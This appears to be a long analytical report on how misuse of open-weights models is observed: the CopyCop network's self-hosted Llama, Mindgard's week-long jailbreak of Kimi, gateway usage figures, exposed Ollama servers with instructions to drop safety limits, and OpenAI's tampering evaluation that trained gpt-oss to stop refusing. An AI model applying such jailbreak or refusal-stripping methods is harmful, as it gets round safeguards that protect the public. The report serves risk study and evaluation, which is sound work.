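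The company had no logs and pieced this together from mistakes and public remarks. Some articles contained stray model output about the request, including a knowledge cutoff of January 2023. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, spoke about an "uncensored" Llama at a round table, and television interview footage showed one of his programs calling Ollama. The Washington Post had reported on the self-hosted models in October 2024, six months after Meta released Llama 3. The newspaper and the US Treasury also linked the servers to funding from Russian military intelligence.

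These findings leave little doubt that the chatbot used a self-hosted Llama. Recorded Future's case for the two derivatives it names as likely candidates is weaker, because it chose them mainly for being the most popular uncensored versions. The stated knowledge cutoff doesn't help much either, since models often get their own cutoff wrong.

In the best-documented new case from 2026, testers got round the safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, jailbroke Kimi 2.6, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its restrictions without changing its weights. After Mindgard's researcher interfered with Kimi's standing instructions, the model produced information about weapons and drugs and created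 an assistant with fewer restrictions than its own. The process took a week.

Mindgard sells protection against this kind of attack, and the CBS report doesn't mention any independent check of whether the dangerous instructions would have worked. The result is better evidence that Kimi's refusals are weak than that the model has expert knowledge of weapons. Mindgard warned Moonshot directly, which could have eliminated the reporting lag. But Moonshot had not replied to Mindgard or CBS, so it isn't clear whether anyone at the company read the warning.

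### Why the record leans towards closed models

In September 2026, George Balston of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, wrote in RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* that most documented criminal activity had involved closed models. His recent examples were a Google report on criminals who had apparently developed an exploit with AI help, an Anthropic analysis of malicious use, and an OpenAI report on a Cambodian scam network that used OpenAI's own service, ChatGPT.

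The same imbalance appeared in Infosecurity Magazine's coverage of PromptLock, a laboratory prototype that used an open model. The magazine covered it alongside Anthropic's reports of three real operations that used Claude, a closed model. An extortionist had used Claude to make tactical decisions and write ransom demands, North Korean workers had used it to get remote jobs under false identities, and another criminal had used it to develop several kinds of ransomware.

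Criminals may prefer closed models. Or they may use open ones just as much, and closed models may dominate the record because their developers have logs to report from. In an example from CBS News, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", which it could find out partly because it oversees a closed system.

A little arithmetic shows why published cases alone cannot settle the matter. Let $p$ be the share of criminal uses that involve open-weights models, $d_o$ the chance that a use of an open-weights model becomes public, and $d_c$ the chance for a closed model. The expected share of open-weights cases in the public record is

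$$\frac{p\,d_o}{p\,d_o+(1-p)\,d_c}.$$

Open-weights models would account for 10 percent of the criminal uses that become public if they were involved in a tenth of all criminal uses and every use were equally likely to become public. The share would be the same if they were involved in half of all criminal uses but uses of closed models were nine times as likely to become public.

There are good reasons to think criminals often prefer closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute's tests put leading open-weights models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. The largest open models are also expensive to run privately. RUSI estimates that the hardware for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy or more than £31,000 a month to rent. Smaller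 models are cheaper, but removing their restrictions can make them worse at following instructions. Recorded Future thinks this is why CopyCop's operators kept publishing the model's remarks by mistake.

Other evidence, however, suggests that open models have advantages for misuse. Raz and colleagues chose them for their ransomware experiments partly because closed services block such requests and may suspend the account. Dougan complained that Western models were poor at promoting Russian news. Criminals can also use an open model through a hosting provider instead of buying hardware. RUSI reviewed the published documentation of five such providers and found no mention of a compulsory safety filter on every prompt and answer. The performance gap between open and closed models is also narrowing. It was still six to ten months for most of 2025, but a model half a year behind the best is probably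 good enough to write a scam message or a fake news article.

Developers' logs must affect which cases become known, because some of the best-known cases are known only from a developer's account of its own customers. The size of that effect is unknown. RUSI urges the British government to clarify police powers "before criminal use becomes routine". The advice is sensible, but it assumes that such use isn't routine already, which can't be established from a record made up so largely of closed-model developers' reports.

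Cases that investigators found without a developer's logs would be better evidence. When police seize a suspect's computer, they may find downloaded model files, chat histories from closed services, or both. If open-weights models turned up in half of these cases but only a tenth of published ones, the logs would explain most of the imbalance. If they turned up in a tenth of both, criminals' preference for closed services would be the better explanation. Investigators would need to leave out arrests that began with a tip from an AI company, since those would reintroduce the same bias. Careless criminals may also be arrested more often, and they are perhaps more likely to use a well-known chatbot.

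Malware samples are easier to collect than seized computers, but they would give a skewed answer. Malware that queries a model during an attack needs access that won't be cut off, which favours open weights. If a criminal only asked a model for help writing the program, the finished code usually won't show which model helped. LAMEHUG, PromptLock and CopyCop can't be used for a count either, because they are included here for their use of open-weights models.

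Hosting providers could supply a fairer comparison by applying the same detection methods that closed developers use and publishing how many abusive accounts they find per million users. Data on what people do after a closed service bans them would also help. If investigators often find the same group using a downloaded model a few weeks later, the crime may be continuing after the ban where the developer can no longer see it.

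## Usage seen by hosting providers and on exposed servers

Companies that sell access to open-weights models publish a fair amount about how many tokens they process but much less about what those tokens contain. The most detailed account comes from OpenRouter, a gateway that passes each programmer's request to a company running the chosen model. Security researchers can also examine model servers that some people run themselves and leave open to the internet. Neither source covers a model running on a machine that only its owner can reach.

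### OpenRouter's hundred trillion tokens

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses over 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter in about two years, focusing on the 13 months to November 2025. Three of the researchers work for OpenRouter and two for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter.

For each request, OpenRouter recorded the time, the model, the company that ran it, the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer, the speed, and whether the model called a tool. The researchers worked from these records and never saw any text.

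OpenRouter ran an automatic classifier on about 0.25 percent of prompts and answers to find out what people were asking for. It used only traffic from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The classifier sent up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt to a Google service, which returned likely subjects, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. OpenRouter dropped any subject below 0.5, and the researchers grouped the rest into broad categories such as programming, translation and roleplay. These labels go back only to May 2025.

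The label depends on the first thousand characters of the text, or about 250 tokens of English. By late 2025 the average prompt was over 6,000 tokens long, and programming prompts often exceeded 20,000, so the label reflects a few percent of the text or less. In many applications that part is probably the standing instructions rather than the user's question. A request for malware that opened like a story could be labeled roleplay. Customers with something to hide could also easily stay out of the sample by paying full price.

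Open-weights models accounted for about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Over the year, Chinese open models averaged 13.0 percent of weekly volume and other open models 13.7 percent. DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens, Alibaba's Qwen models 5.6 trillion and Meta's Llama models 4.0 trillion.

Roleplay, which here includes games, interactive stories and adult material, made up about 52 percent of the tokens open models processed. Programming made up another 15 to 20 percent. For Chinese open models, roleplay made up 33 percent, and programming and technology together made up 39 percent.

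A company that promotes its model with mathematics and coding scores might learn something from the roleplay figure, but the figure measures only what people ask for, not how well the model does it. A new kind of use would also be hard to spot, because it would probably be classified under "others", which the researchers leave out of most of their analysis. They acknowledge that a predefined list limits how they can classify novel behaviour.

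Aubakirova and colleagues' analysis of returning customers comes closer to detecting an ability. They grouped users by the month they first tried a model and counted how many used it again in later months. They argue that when one group stays much longer than the others, the model has probably met a need that earlier models could not. Among users who started with DeepSeek R1 in April 2025, the share still using it fell and then, unusually, rose again around the third month. The researchers suggest that those who returned had tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their work.

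That explanation may be right, but a price change or trouble at a competitor could produce the same curve. Even if it is, the records don't show what the work was. DeepSeek could take the curve as a reason to ask its users.

### How much of the market a gateway sees

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, used OpenRouter's daily counts from May to September 2025 to study why businesses still mostly pay for closed models. On average, open models handled 20.67 percent of the tokens but brought in only 4.18 percent of the revenue, because they cost about a sixth as much. They scored about 90 percent as high as closed models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Nagle and Yue estimate that users could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching wherever an open model was both cheaper and better on the tests. They acknowledge that customers may have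 had good reasons not to switch, such as reliability or trust.

They put OpenRouter's share of the whole market for running language models at just under 1 percent, which is the more useful figure for judging visibility. Their other numbers imply an even smaller share. They describe possible savings of $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter as 57 to 80 percent of its revenue, which puts that revenue at about $182 million for the year. Their lowest estimate for the whole market is $35.1 billion, so OpenRouter would have about half a percent of spending.

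The study also leaves out fine-tuned models, and it largely leaves out chatbot subscriptions because it focuses on API access. Leaving out fine-tuned models matters most here, because many of the abilities outsiders have found in released weights came from altering the weights.

OpenRouter's customers are unusual in having chosen a service that makes switching between models easy, so they may use open models more than most businesses do. But the data omit anyone who runs an open model privately. Nagle and Yue answer that organisations worried about security also buy closed models directly from the developers, so both kinds of use go uncounted. They measure neither, and call a complete count of open-model use "nearly impossible" because so much of it may be local.

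### Growth in 2026

Newer figures are much higher, but most come from companies or investors with an interest in the market. Vercel, which sells access to models through its own gateway, publishes monthly shares. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers June, and Vercel later added July. The August figures are from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. The table gives the share of Vercel's traffic that went to open-weights models:

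| Month in 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

TechCentral.ie gives 13 percent for April, so Vercel may have revised its figures. Either way, the share rose at least fourfold in four months.

One developer accounts for much of the rise. DeepSeek had less than 1 percent of Vercel's tokens in April but was second only to Anthropic in July, when its V4 Flash model alone processed nearly a fifth of the total. But tokens are a poor guide to the number of users. Vercel's *Open weight models for teams routing production traffic off frontier APIs* reports that only about one in eight enterprise teams was running an open-weights model in production. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* for the three months to mid-November 2026 list no DeepSeek model among the six used by the most teams.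 A few customers running automated programs all day could account for most of the tokens.

OpenRouter has grown even faster. Its weekly volume rose from about 4.9 trillion tokens in September 2025 to about 115 trillion a year later, according to 一色 (Isshiki), who read the figures from the company's public chart for the Japanese article *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超*. Two of the ten most used models in the later week were free, so some of the growth may reflect price more than new ability. According to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, OpenRouter processed 172 trillion tokens in the week of 5 to 11 October 2026. That is more than the 2025 study covered in two years.

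In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the venture investor Tunguz calculates from OpenRouter's data that open-weights models accounted for 69.1 percent of the tokens he could assign to a named open or closed model. He adds that open models are still a fraction of all use.

Press reports more often count usage of Chinese models than of open-weights models, and the two groups only partly overlap. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) repeats a Bloomberg estimate for American companies. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attributes 86.74 trillion of October's 172 trillion tokens to Chinese models and 18.97 trillion to American models, but doesn't explain the other 66 trillion. Many of the Chinese models are open, but RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* points out that Alibaba first kept Qwen 3.8-Max closed and then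 opened a small version. Several American models are also open, including OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Each of these percentages describes the customers of one of the two gateways. They show that open models have become very popular with programmers who compare prices, but they can't be generalized to all language model users.

### Small models on private machines

The OpenRouter study found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share to larger ones. Mozilla.ai, a company that makes tools for running open models, objected in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* that developers build small models to run on ordinary computers, through programs such as llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio, and that none of this use reaches OpenRouter. People might be using small models for a great deal of translation, summarising and data processing that no gateway can count.

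Aubakirova and colleagues had said much the same, warning that people often run small models themselves and that total use of these models may have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell. Their use could even have grown on OpenRouter. Total traffic there grew 23-fold in the year to September 2026. If open-model traffic grew as much, small models could fall from 20 percent of it to 2 percent and still process more than twice as many tokens as before.

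The objection is right that the data leave out private use, but Mozilla.ai gives no figures on how large that use is. The available evidence is indirect. On Hugging Face, an account that repackages models for personal computers had more downloads in a year than DeepSeek or Qwen, which suggests that many people at least try running models at home. The servers that security researchers have found on the open internet also mostly run small models.

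Vercel estimates that a company would have to process more than 50 million tokens a day before renting its own processors cost less than buying access to an open model from a hosting provider. Vercel has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it doesn't apply to anyone who already owns a suitable laptop or can't let the data leave their premises. Still, the estimate suggests that businesses choosing on price alone will usually use a provider that could log their requests.

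Gateway counts probably capture a larger share of the use of very large models than of smaller ones. RedMonk considers it very unlikely that people will run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on their own hardware. IBM, by contrast, designed its Granite models of 30 billion parameters or fewer partly to run on customers' own premises.

Mozilla.ai proposes a remedy, its any-llm-platform, which records usage even when the model runs on a laptop, if the user has chosen to send requests through Mozilla.ai's software. With enough volunteers, this could produce the first real data on local use. Mozilla.ai's article also advertises the product, and it does not suggest that the model's developer would receive the records.

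### Servers left open to the internet

Ollama, the program that PromptLock and the CopyCop network used to run their models, normally accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on. Changing one setting makes it answer anyone on the internet. In *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the American security company SentinelOne, describes its search for such machines with Censys, another American security company, which scans the internet for reachable computers. The Hacker News (2026) reported the results in January.

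The researchers scanned the internet and recorded which machines responded as Ollama servers. Anyone who queries an Ollama server can get a list of its installed models and the kinds of request they support, and sometimes the system prompt, so the researchers did not need to see anyone's conversations. Over 293 days they made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. A little over 30 percent of the exposed hosts were in China.

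Most of these hosts appeared only briefly. The scan detected 36 percent of them only once. Another 13 percent, about 23,000 hosts, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76 percent of the observations. If the researchers identified hosts by internet address, the total may count some home computers several times, because home connections often change address.

A separate search, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, confidently identified only about 10,600 exposed servers. This does not necessarily conflict with the larger figure, which adds up everything seen in nearly ten months. Censys also sent each server two harmless questions, including "What is your purpose?", and about 1,500 servers answered at least one. Many of the rest may have been running without a working model, or may have rejected prompts from strangers.

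Llama models were the most common on the exposed servers, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. The order was the same whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or days. Models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were on 26 percent of hosts, and each of the two smaller size bands was almost as common. Among copies with a recorded compression format, 72 percent stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of the usual 16.

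A scan of exposed servers could show Meta, Alibaba or Google whether people are running compressed versions of their models, without revealing any prompts. This would help them decide what to test, because compression can change how well a model performs, and an evaluation at full precision may not match what most of these people are running.

The scan is less informative about tools. About 48 percent of hosts reported a model that supports tool-calling, meaning it can write a request for another program to carry out, such as a search or a command. Tool-calling support describes what the software accepts and doesn't show that the owner has connected any tools or that the model has used them. Someone who downloaded a recent Llama model just to chat could be in the 48 percent. SentinelLABS nevertheless calls the hosts that stay online "configured for action".

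SentinelLABS also found 201 hosts, about 0.1 percent of the total, whose standing instructions told the model to ignore its safety restrictions. This count is a minimum because the researchers could see only the instructions that servers exposed, and could recognise only standard wording in them. Someone running one of the thousands of altered models that 10a Labs counted on Hugging Face would not need such instructions.

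A scan of this kind finds only people who changed Ollama's default setting, by mistake or on purpose, so it can't represent private use in general. It probably misses careful organisations and anyone using llama.cpp or LM Studio instead. Nobody knows what fraction of Ollama users expose their servers, so the count of 175,108 can't be reliably scaled up to a total. The scan also counts machines rather than how much they are used, so a server that has been idle for a month looks much like one that answers thousands of prompts a day.

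Even the owner of an exposed server may not know how it is being used. SentinelLABS warns that strangers can use one to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. The researchers could not classify the network behind 16 to 19 percent of hosts, depending on the method, which makes it harder to find someone to warn.

### What a host can keep and pass on

A request sent via a gateway passes through at least two companies. Vercel's gateway does not run models. It records each request's token count, response time and cost, and customers can sort these records by user or project. It has no built-in filter for harmful content. The records are enough for billing, but a model could easily show a new ability without leaving any trace in them.

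The hosting provider can keep the full text if its contract with the customer allows it, but a popular open model may have many providers. Nagle and Yue counted 16 that offered DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter. As 一色 (Isshiki) explains, OpenRouter chooses among them by price and availability unless the customer names one, so a customer's successive requests can go to different providers. No single provider would then have a full record of how that customer used the model.

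OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* publishes token counts for each model under a licence that lets anyone republish the data, and a developer can download the figures for its own models and its competitors'. Outside researchers can get more detail. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025), a study of models that use external tools, used a 90-day export of OpenRouter's token records. Nagle and Yue, however, could not get figures for how much each hosting provider handled.

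None of these studies describes a hosting provider passing its customers' prompts and answers to the developer of an open model. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the studies weren't designed to find such arrangements and the contracts may well be private. However, a developer that hosts its own model would receive the text of any request that a gateway sends to it.

Some OpenRouter customers let the company analyse their prompts in return for a discount. A developer could offer to pay hosting providers for the same kind of sample, with their customers' consent. The sample would cover only the minority who agreed, but it would include actual requests and answers instead of totals.

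The table below assumes that everyone who can keep a log does so:

| How the model runs | Developer | Hosting provider or gateway | Internet scanner | Nobody but the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own service, including a trial before release | Prompts and answers | Nothing | Nothing | What the user does with the answers |
| At a hosting provider | Whatever the provider agrees to share | Prompts and answers | Nothing | What the user does with the answers |
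| Through a gateway to a hosting provider | Public token counts | Gateway: token counts, timing and cost, and text if it samples prompts. Host: prompts and answers | Nothing | What the user does with the answers |
| On rented processors | Nothing | Machines and hours rented | Nothing, unless the server is exposed | Prompts, answers and any changes to the weights |
| On the user's own machine, open to the internet | Published scan results | Nothing | Address, installed models, supported functions and sometimes standing instructions | Prompts, answers and most changes to the weights, though strangers may be using the machine too |
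| On the user's own machine, closed to the internet | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

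## gpt-oss: a developer's attempt to find the worst case before release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could not add safeguards to downloaded copies or take them back.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI researchers altered it as an attacker might, training it to be as capable as they could make it in dangerous areas of biology and cybersecurity, and then measured the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this tampering evaluation, a test of what a model can do after someone has altered its weights. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests.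 Wallace and colleagues object that such figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would change.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The researchers imagined a group that understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. It could train a finished model much further but could not build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this group, the researchers used OpenAI's own system for training its reasoning models, which outsiders don't have.

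The assumption about building a model from scratch is weaker than it looks. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, which would cost about $4 million to $6 million at a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. An attacker with a high seven-figure budget could pay for that computing, but would still need the data, the expertise and enough money to cover failed experiments.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold called High for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues did their malicious training in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement because they thought gpt-oss was too far below High there for a little extra training to matter. They worked only on the larger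 model, using a nearly finished version that was similar in ability to the released one.

### Training and test results

The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests held up. They then trained it for biology on specialist material and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They published only an outline of the method and kept the altered weights private.

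They compared the results with three open-weights models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The comparison with o3 was especially important because OpenAI had already judged that model to be below High. The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss did on the main biology tests:

| Test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write answers about creating biological threats | about 20% | Above the experts |
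| Tacit knowledge | Choose answers that depend on practical experience | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% | Below the experts |

The long-form questions show most clearly why a developer should test altered weights. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, so an ordinary test would have made it look harmless. After the malicious training, it scored higher than the experts. This doesn't mean that gpt-oss was better at biology than they were, because the experts' score was low and a model that writes at length may simply mention more of the points in the marking scheme.

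The procedure tests are probably closer to what a novice would need in a laboratory, but their scores are rough. Models answered 52 questions in TroubleshootingBench, so a single question is worth almost two points. At a score near the experts' 36.4 percent, the standard error from the choice of questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.364\times0.636}{52}}\approx 0.067,$$

or nearly seven points. The expert threshold is also uncertain, because OpenAI set it at the 80th percentile of only 12 people.

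Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. The model card ranks o3 first on every test for which it gives a ranking, including tacit knowledge. The one-point difference is minor, but the two documents should agree. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests, on which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

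Cybersecurity training achieved much less. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the model improved by less than the margin of error and finished three points behind o3. It had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals could not help. Web access rarely helped either. Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as wasting time, misusing tools and giving up too early on a promising approach.

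The researchers also tried training on another model's successful solutions and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points. Attackers can simply try again, however, so the researchers estimated how the score would rise with the number of attempts $k$, using the formula

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $p$ is the success rate for one attempt, and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that fail for the same reasons. If $p$ is 20 percent and the attempts are independent, $\alpha$ is 1 and at least one of 12 attempts succeeds 93 percent of the time. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, that falls to 54 percent. Wallace and colleagues estimate from their fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. They think a well-resourced attacker might manage that many when searching public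 code for weaknesses, but that so many attempts would be hard to hide on a live system.

OpenAI also tested whole attacks on five simulated networks, and every model scored zero without hints. (The paper suggests that some succeeded with hints, but the model card says none did.) A model with a small success rate could still score zero in a limited number of trials. OpenAI ran 30 trials on each network, and a model that succeeds in one attempt in twenty has a $0.95^{30}$, or about 21 percent, chance of failing 30 independent attempts. An attacker using that model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. gpt-oss is very unlikely to have had such a success rate on all five networks, but it might have had one on a single network.

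### From the scores to the release

One of OpenAI's two arguments for releasing the weights was that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored below o3, which was itself below High. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area.

This argument is stronger for cybersecurity, where OpenAI considered o3 well below High, than for biology. METR (2025), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out in its review of the study that o3 was already close to High in biology and had passed the expert baseline in three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. In July, a few weeks before the release, OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. A modest improvement in finding laboratory mistakes could therefore have mattered a great deal.

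OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss would add little to the danger from open models that people could already download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this added danger marginal risk, which is the increase in risk to society from a release beyond what existing models and other technology already pose. On most biology tests, at least one other open model scored close to gpt-oss. But on TroubleshootingBench, both the released and fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models.

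The comparison probably overstated the fine-tuned version's lead, because the researchers did not give its competitors the same malicious training. DeepSeek's or Moonshot's model might have improved just as much. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this, and a smaller lead would support their conclusion that the added risk was small.

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline that rises as other models are released. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while the work was under way. OpenAI reports that, because of these newer models, gpt-oss no longer significantly raised the state of the art. If ten successive releases each score two points higher than the last, each step looks small, but the final release scores 20 points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues warn of this cumulative increase and recommend that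 developers also consider absolute risk.

### What the reviewers could examine

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on the method before the release. The reviewers saw an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and results from applying the same training to another OpenAI model, o4-mini. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added training material closer to ProtocolQA and introduced a new laboratory test whose questions were not online. It declined to repeat all the tests with a more elaborate method of choosing among several answers, because it expected little gain.

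METR submitted 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI said it had incorporated nine of those. METR counts eight, plus one that OpenAI only partly addressed, which probably explains the difference.

The request that OpenAI partly addressed was for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI said it decides by weighing test results, threats and safeguards together. When METR asked again, the company said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them, the reasoning behind them or how it had recorded them. Outsiders can therefore check whether fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3, but they cannot check whether OpenAI's thresholds were reasonable.

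The reviewers' task was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether the company should release the weights. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes its own weights for others to build on.

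METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the review. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. The review is good evidence that OpenAI took technical criticism seriously, but it can't count as independent approval of the release.

### A lower bound on what the weights can do

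Che (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, notes that tests which only feed inputs to a model give a lower bound on its worst behaviour, and the same goes for tests of altered weights. Let $S(m)$ be the score that the weights reach with method $m$, $T$ the set of methods that the researchers tried and $M$ the set of all possible methods. Then

$$\max_{m\in T}S(m)\le\max_{m\in M}S(m).$$

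OpenAI's results are a lower bound on what the weights can do because, apart from random error in the scores, trying another method can raise the best known result but never lower it. OpenAI describes the results inconsistently. Its researchers write of finding the "ceiling" for misuse, and the biology section of its model card refers to upper-bound capabilities, but the card's cybersecurity section describes the results as likely "lower bounds".

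The estimate could still be too high for a particular attacker. A criminal group does not have OpenAI's internal training system, which is one of the methods in $T$, so it would probably get less out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did unless it had better data or tools. The result is an upper limit on what most attackers can do only if OpenAI's researchers are better than those attackers at getting capabilities out of the model. That is an assumption about people, and test scores can't prove it.

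Wallace and colleagues describe several ways others might do better. Their training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown weaknesses in real software. They also used simple programs to connect the model to its tools, although earlier studies had improved performance with systems that track progress and divide up the work. This last limitation seems the most important for cybersecurity, because gpt-oss often failed at managing long tasks. Better software around the model might reduce these failures without further changes to the weights.

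Further general training might also supply dangerous knowledge that gpt-oss lacked. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of its training data and cut some other biology data by roughly half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker might gain little by putting the data back. But the two models may differ in other ways. Casper and colleagues also cite other experiments in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, and they suggest that the result may depend on how developers filter the data.

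There are still good reasons to take the estimate seriously. Few groups know the model as well as OpenAI does or have as much experience with this kind of training. The researchers also tried several quite different methods without finding much hidden ability in cybersecurity. If a large amount had been easy to reach, at least one method would probably have revealed some of it. The tests could also detect a large change, since one biology score rose from about zero to above the expert level.

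The s1 examples probably helped Qwen2.5 so much partly because Alibaba had not yet trained that model to reason at length. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to do this, and the released model solved 95.8 percent of the AIME 2024 problems without tools. Because OpenAI had already made the easiest gains in reasoning, an outsider would be less likely to get a similarly large improvement from the same method.

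However, OpenAI's estimate of the most an attacker could achieve with gpt-oss should become less reliable each year. An attacker in late 2026 can train gpt-oss on solutions from much better models than those available in mid-2025, and can connect it to better tools. The estimate remains valid as a lower bound.

### What outsiders found after release

OpenAI's estimate would be too low if someone altered gpt-oss-120b to do clearly better at dangerous biology or cyber tasks than OpenAI's own altered version did. Most of the best-known outside research has addressed other questions, often using the smaller model.

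When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it also announced a red-teaming challenge with $500,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Entrants looked for previously unreported bad behaviour in gpt-oss-20b, such as deceiving users or cheating at tasks. The challenge helps find faults in the released model, but it doesn't bear on the worst-case estimate, because a model may deceive people without knowing any more biology. OpenAI also did its malicious training on the larger model.

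Soon after the release, the researcher Jack Morris tried to recover the behaviour of a base model, which is a language model before its developer trains it to hold conversations and follow instructions. He fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b to continue ordinary text instead of reasoning and answering as an assistant. The fine-tuned model could recite passages from copyrighted books and no longer reliably refused harmful requests.

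Morris's work supports the part of OpenAI's study on refusals by confirming that an outsider with far less computing power can remove much of the behaviour OpenAI added at the end of training. It doesn't test the biology and cyber estimates, since reciting a novel is very different from correcting a laboratory procedure. It is also uncertain whether he recovered the original base model, because OpenAI never published that model for comparison.

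Outside testers also noticed that gpt-oss-120b scored differently depending on which hosting provider ran it. This can happen even when every provider has the same weights. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with its own conversation format, and warns in the model card that using the format properly is "critical" for the best performance. A provider might, for instance, fail to remove the model's reasoning from earlier turns.

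Settings can affect a model's score as much as mistakes can. gpt-oss-120b solved 56.3 percent of the AIME 2024 problems with reasoning effort set to low, compared with 95.8 percent on high. OpenAI used the highest setting for its dangerous-capability tests, so a lower score from a provider does not contradict its estimate. But an outside tester could badly underestimate the model by accident, and OpenAI could have underestimated the competing models it tested in the same way.

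PromptLock, the ransomware prototype that used gpt-oss-20b, doesn't contradict the estimate either. OpenAI's simulated networks required models to find a way through several weaknesses without help, but PromptLock did not have to break into a machine.

A strong modified version of the model could in principle overturn the conclusion, and people had plenty of opportunity to make one. Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b's downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. But a higher score in programming or mathematics would be only indirect evidence about dangerous abilities. Whoever made the modified version would need to run the same biology and cyber tests, but OpenAI has never published the tacit-knowledge questions.

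OpenAI's estimate is even harder to refute because the company keeps its thresholds secret. If someone raised gpt-oss above o3 on every test, that would refute the comparison with o3, but nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the altered model had reached High. People who made a dangerous derivative might also have good reasons not to publish it. The fact that these outside findings haven't refuted OpenAI's estimate therefore supports it only mildly.

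### How rare such testing is

The survey by Casper and colleagues of the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families also covers tampering evaluations. The table shows how much each developer wrote about selecting training data for safety and about testing altered weights:

| Model family | Developer | Selecting safe training data | Tampering evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
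| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
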